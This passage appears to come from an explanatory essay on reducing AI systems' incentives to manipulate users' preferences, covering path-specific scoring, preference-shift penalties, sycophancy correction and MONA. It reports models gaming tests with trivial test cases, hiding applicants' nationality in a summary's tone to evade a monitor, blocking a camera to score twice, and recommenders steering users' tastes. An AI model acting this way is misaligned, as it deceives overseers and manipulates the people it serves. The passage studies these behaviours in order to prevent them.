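Suppose a designer rewards the Latin helper for success at whatever goal the person ends up with, but holds the goal at the difficult passage when scoring:

| What the helper does | Ordinary reward | Goal held fixed | Goal held fixed, person tested later and alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coaches | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Does the task itself | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
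| Talks the person into an easier goal | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Persuasion's score falls to 0.30 because it is calculated as if the person still attempts the difficult passage, with no more skill than before. Coaching and doing the task keep their scores, since neither depends on changing the goal. The AI no longer gains by steering the person, but it still scores highest by replacing them.

Testing the person later, without help, removes an AI tutor's gain from doing the work for them, provided the goal is also fixed in that test. If an examiner chooses the test passage, the goal is actually fixed, so nobody has to simulate what the person would have wanted without the tutor's influence. Hiding the tutor's words before the test similarly removes the gain from giving the person a finished solution.

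### Choosing the default

The result depends on what the designer assumes would have happened to the person's preferences. Farquhar and colleagues describe three ways to estimate this:

| Baseline | Preferences used in the scoring | When it is suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Those the person would develop under a trusted default policy | Designers can simulate the whole system |
| State | Those predicted by a rule for how preferences usually develop | Designers know how preferences tend to change |
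| Fixed | Those the person has now | Designers expect little change |

The estimate must not depend on the helper's action, even indirectly, or the control incentive returns.

These baselines have much in common with objectives that Carroll and colleagues compared in their 2024 paper, and they share some of the same weaknesses. The policy baseline resembles the natural shifts rule, so it too gives no credit for the changes people seek from a teacher or therapist. Freezing preferences at their starting value can cause reward lock-in, as it did with Bob and the conspiracy theories. Updating the fixed value before each decision would stop the assistant from converting Bob again after he had recovered. But while he still believed the theories, the assistant would keep showing them to him because he wanted them, and this would maintain his belief.

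### Influence without an incentive

An AI can still influence someone after its control incentive is removed, but it gains nothing through that influence. The method is therefore safe only if the delicate variable is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable because people already withstand competing attempts to influence them, but they acknowledge that stability is hard to prove.

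Their main experiment simulates an unstable case with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who click on recommendations become more active, and all users grow more interested in the topics they see. The researchers trained a population of recommenders and periodically replaced the worst with copies of the best. Under the ordinary reward, this favours recommenders that attract predictable users and make their tastes even more predictable.

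Path-specific scoring slowed the drift in users' preferences but did not stop it. It did not noticeably reduce accuracy, and it added less than 15% to training time. All three baselines had similar effects, though the policy baseline worked slightly better. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift, and an accurate one caused more because it kept showing people topics they already liked. Similarly, a tutor that teaches only through football examples might increase a student's interest in football, whether or not its reward depends on that interest.

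Designers also need to know what affects what and to observe the delicate variable, which is difficult when it is a belief or a preference. Experiments alone cannot determine a path-specific score for effects that unfold over more than one step. The score combines what the helper did with the preferences the person would have developed if it had done something else, and nobody can observe both in the same person. A simulator can calculate the score, but the result is only as accurate as its model of the person. Choosing which variables to mark as delicate is also partly an ethical decision. If designers mark a student's beliefs about algebra as delicate, a tutor gets no reward for correcting them.

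### Related tests on other systems

In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, Sahbane and Ward (2023) tried to prevent deception in two simple games by using path-specific objectives to remove the paths that made it worthwhile. A related method from 2026 works on language models, but it protects the model's answers from the user's influence rather than protecting the user from the model's influence.

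Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Resist and Update*, wanted a model to change its answer in response to evidence but not to pressure. Evidence and pressure are hard to separate in ordinary conversation because a user who disagrees may know something. The researchers therefore gave models puzzles in which the correct probability could be calculated, and stated how reliable the user was. The same disagreement counted as evidence if the user was reliable and only as pressure otherwise. Under pressure, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model abandoned its original answer 77% of the time.

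The method runs the model twice. The first run uses a prompt that contains all the evidence but none of the pressure. The second uses the full prompt, but the software sets part of the model's internal state to the values from the first run. Like path-specific scoring, this replaces the effect of an unwanted influence with an estimate of what would have happened without it.

| Method | Resisted pressure | Updated on evidence |
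|---|---|---|
| Two runs | 100% | 100% |
| One run, with a learned approximation | 73% | 97% |

Training a model only to resist pressure worked much less well, because the model then updated on evidence about 1% of the time. A rule against all influence can therefore also remove useful influence.

The two-run method works only if someone can write a version of the prompt without the pressure. This is easy for a puzzle but much harder when a single sentence contains both an argument and a threat. Yang and Yeung's results, from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, are encouraging for reducing sycophancy. They do not show that a similar correction would stop a chatbot from changing its user's preferences, because that would require knowing what the user would have wanted without the conversation.

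### Penalising changes in preferences

Designers can also leave the incentive in place and try to outweigh it. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) begin by training a neural network on past recommendations and users' choices. They use it to simulate how users' preferences would develop under a new recommendation policy before anyone deploys it.

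They then compare the predicted changes with "safe shifts" that they trust not to be especially harmful. One safe shift is no change at all. The other is the change that would occur under a recommender that picks items at random, which they use as a rough substitute for having no recommender. The training objective adds three scores together:

engagement as judged by the user's current preferences
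\+ *v*₁ × engagement as judged by their initial preferences
\+ *v*₂ × engagement as judged by the preferences they would have developed naturally

Here *v*₁ and *v*₂ set the weights of the second and third scores. A system that changes people's tastes to suit its recommendations does well on the first score and badly on the others.

The experiment used simulated users whose preferences tended to move towards whatever would be more satisfying given the content on offer. All three scores had equal weight. These are the average totals over each user's interactions:

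| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step horizon, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| One-step horizon, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon system drove users' preferences towards one small region, but with it, preferences stayed much closer to the safe shifts. The long-horizon system did worse than the short-horizon one when neither was penalised, but better when both were, presumably because it could then plan to avoid unwanted shifts.

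Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but a company might not accept it. The penalised system was trained to increase the sum, so the rise in the sum is better evidence that the method can achieve its stated objective than that users would be better off.

In practice, a company would have to train and evaluate the system using its learned model of users. Training on the learned model still worked: the true sums were 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it. The learned model also ranked the two systems correctly, but it estimated the unpenalised system's sum at 7.17, more than twice the true value, which made that system look much less harmful than it was. Real users would probably be harder to model, and the researchers had designed the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded.

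Path-specific scoring also avoids the difficulty of choosing weights. With a penalty of this kind, the total reward in the Latin example is effectively the ordinary reward plus a weight *w* times success at the original goal. Persuasion earns 0.90, since nobody translates the original passage, and coaching earns 0.60 + 0.60*w*, so coaching beats persuasion only if *w* exceeds 0.5. Doing the task earns 0.95 + 0.95*w*, the highest score at any weight.

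Kanwal and Tran propose a cap instead of a penalty. They would compare a person's expected preferences under the AI with those under a baseline policy, and limit both the total difference and the change in any single step. Unlike a penalty, a cap can't be outweighed by a large gain in engagement. But it treats welcome and unwelcome changes of the same size alike, and designers would still have to decide how to measure the size of a change.

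### Short horizons with an overseer's approval

Training for only the next reward can also remove incentives for gradual influence, though a short horizon may hide harm that appears later, as with clickbait. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, address this by adding an overseer who looks ahead on the AI's behalf. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, the AI's reward is

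immediate reward + the overseer's approval

where approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help in future. Training adjusts the action using this reward alone, so what happens at later steps never makes an earlier action more likely.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, today's action can affect later rewards by changing later states. Under MONA, those later rewards are not credited to today's action. The paper proves that the AI therefore has no control incentive over later states, only over the current state, the immediate reward and the approval. A chatbot could not gain by spending ten messages making someone easier to please, unless the overseer also approved of the individual messages.

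The researchers tested this on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, in two tasks. In the first, the model wrote tests for a computer program and then wrote the program. A judge scored whether the tests were valid, and the program's score depended on passing them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write valid but trivial tests and then programs that passed them without solving the problem. MONA led to lower scores during training, but its programs did better on separate high-quality tests.

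In the second task, the model summarised a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve the loan from the summary alone. The data were constructed so that nationality perfectly predicted the correct decision. Under ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary. It described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one, which the monitor for mentions of nationality did not detect. Under MONA, the decisions did not depend on nationality.

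Both methods used the same judges and monitors, so the difference came from how training used the rewards. This is good evidence for the theory, but each task had only two steps, and the researchers designed both tasks so that cheating would earn more reward. They also told the model in the programming task to act as a bad programmer, so that it had room to improve.

### Why approval must not depend on success

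MONA is harder to combine with a success reward than these results might suggest. In another version of the loan task, the researchers based approval on what happened when a frozen copy of the model finished the job. The model being trained soon learned to signal nationality to the frozen copy, and the cheating returned. The overseer must therefore judge whether a plan seems good without seeing how it turned out.

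For a tutor, this means that developers could use a student's test result to reward only the last message before the test. A teacher or a judge model would have to assess the earlier messages on how helpful they seemed. The tutor could then gain by impressing the teacher or judge model, as tutors can when developers train them on scores for their teaching. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA leaves an incentive to manipulate the overseer's approval. MONA also does not prevent single-step cheating, such as a flattering reply or a last message that gives away the answer.

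MONA therefore conflicts with the remedy that worked for the shopping chatbot, in which customers rated the service after learning how their purchase turned out. Farquhar and colleagues argue that waiting for the outcome gives the AI a reason to influence it or how people will see it. They would avoid feedback based on outcomes for future systems much more capable than people, and use better oversight to catch single-step cheating. For shopping, the delayed rating still seems more practical.

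MONA may also make an AI less capable, because the AI cannot learn good strategies that the overseer does not recognise as good. The researchers intend MONA for systems whose strategies people can no longer reliably evaluate. They do not recommend it for current systems, where they consider monitoring sufficient.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, examined what happens when the overseer is imperfect. In Camera Dropbox, a small grid world, the AI is supposed to push one box into a hole, but it can block a camera and score twice. In the original team's released results, the AI cheated in 91.5% of cases with ordinary reinforcement learning. With MONA and a perfect overseer, it never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

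Heath replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned from examples. In the best run, the AI again never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an AI that rarely completes the task has few chances to cheat. Heath trained the AI in that run for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most versions only once. With longer training, the AI might learn to do the task properly or to exploit the overseer's mistakes.
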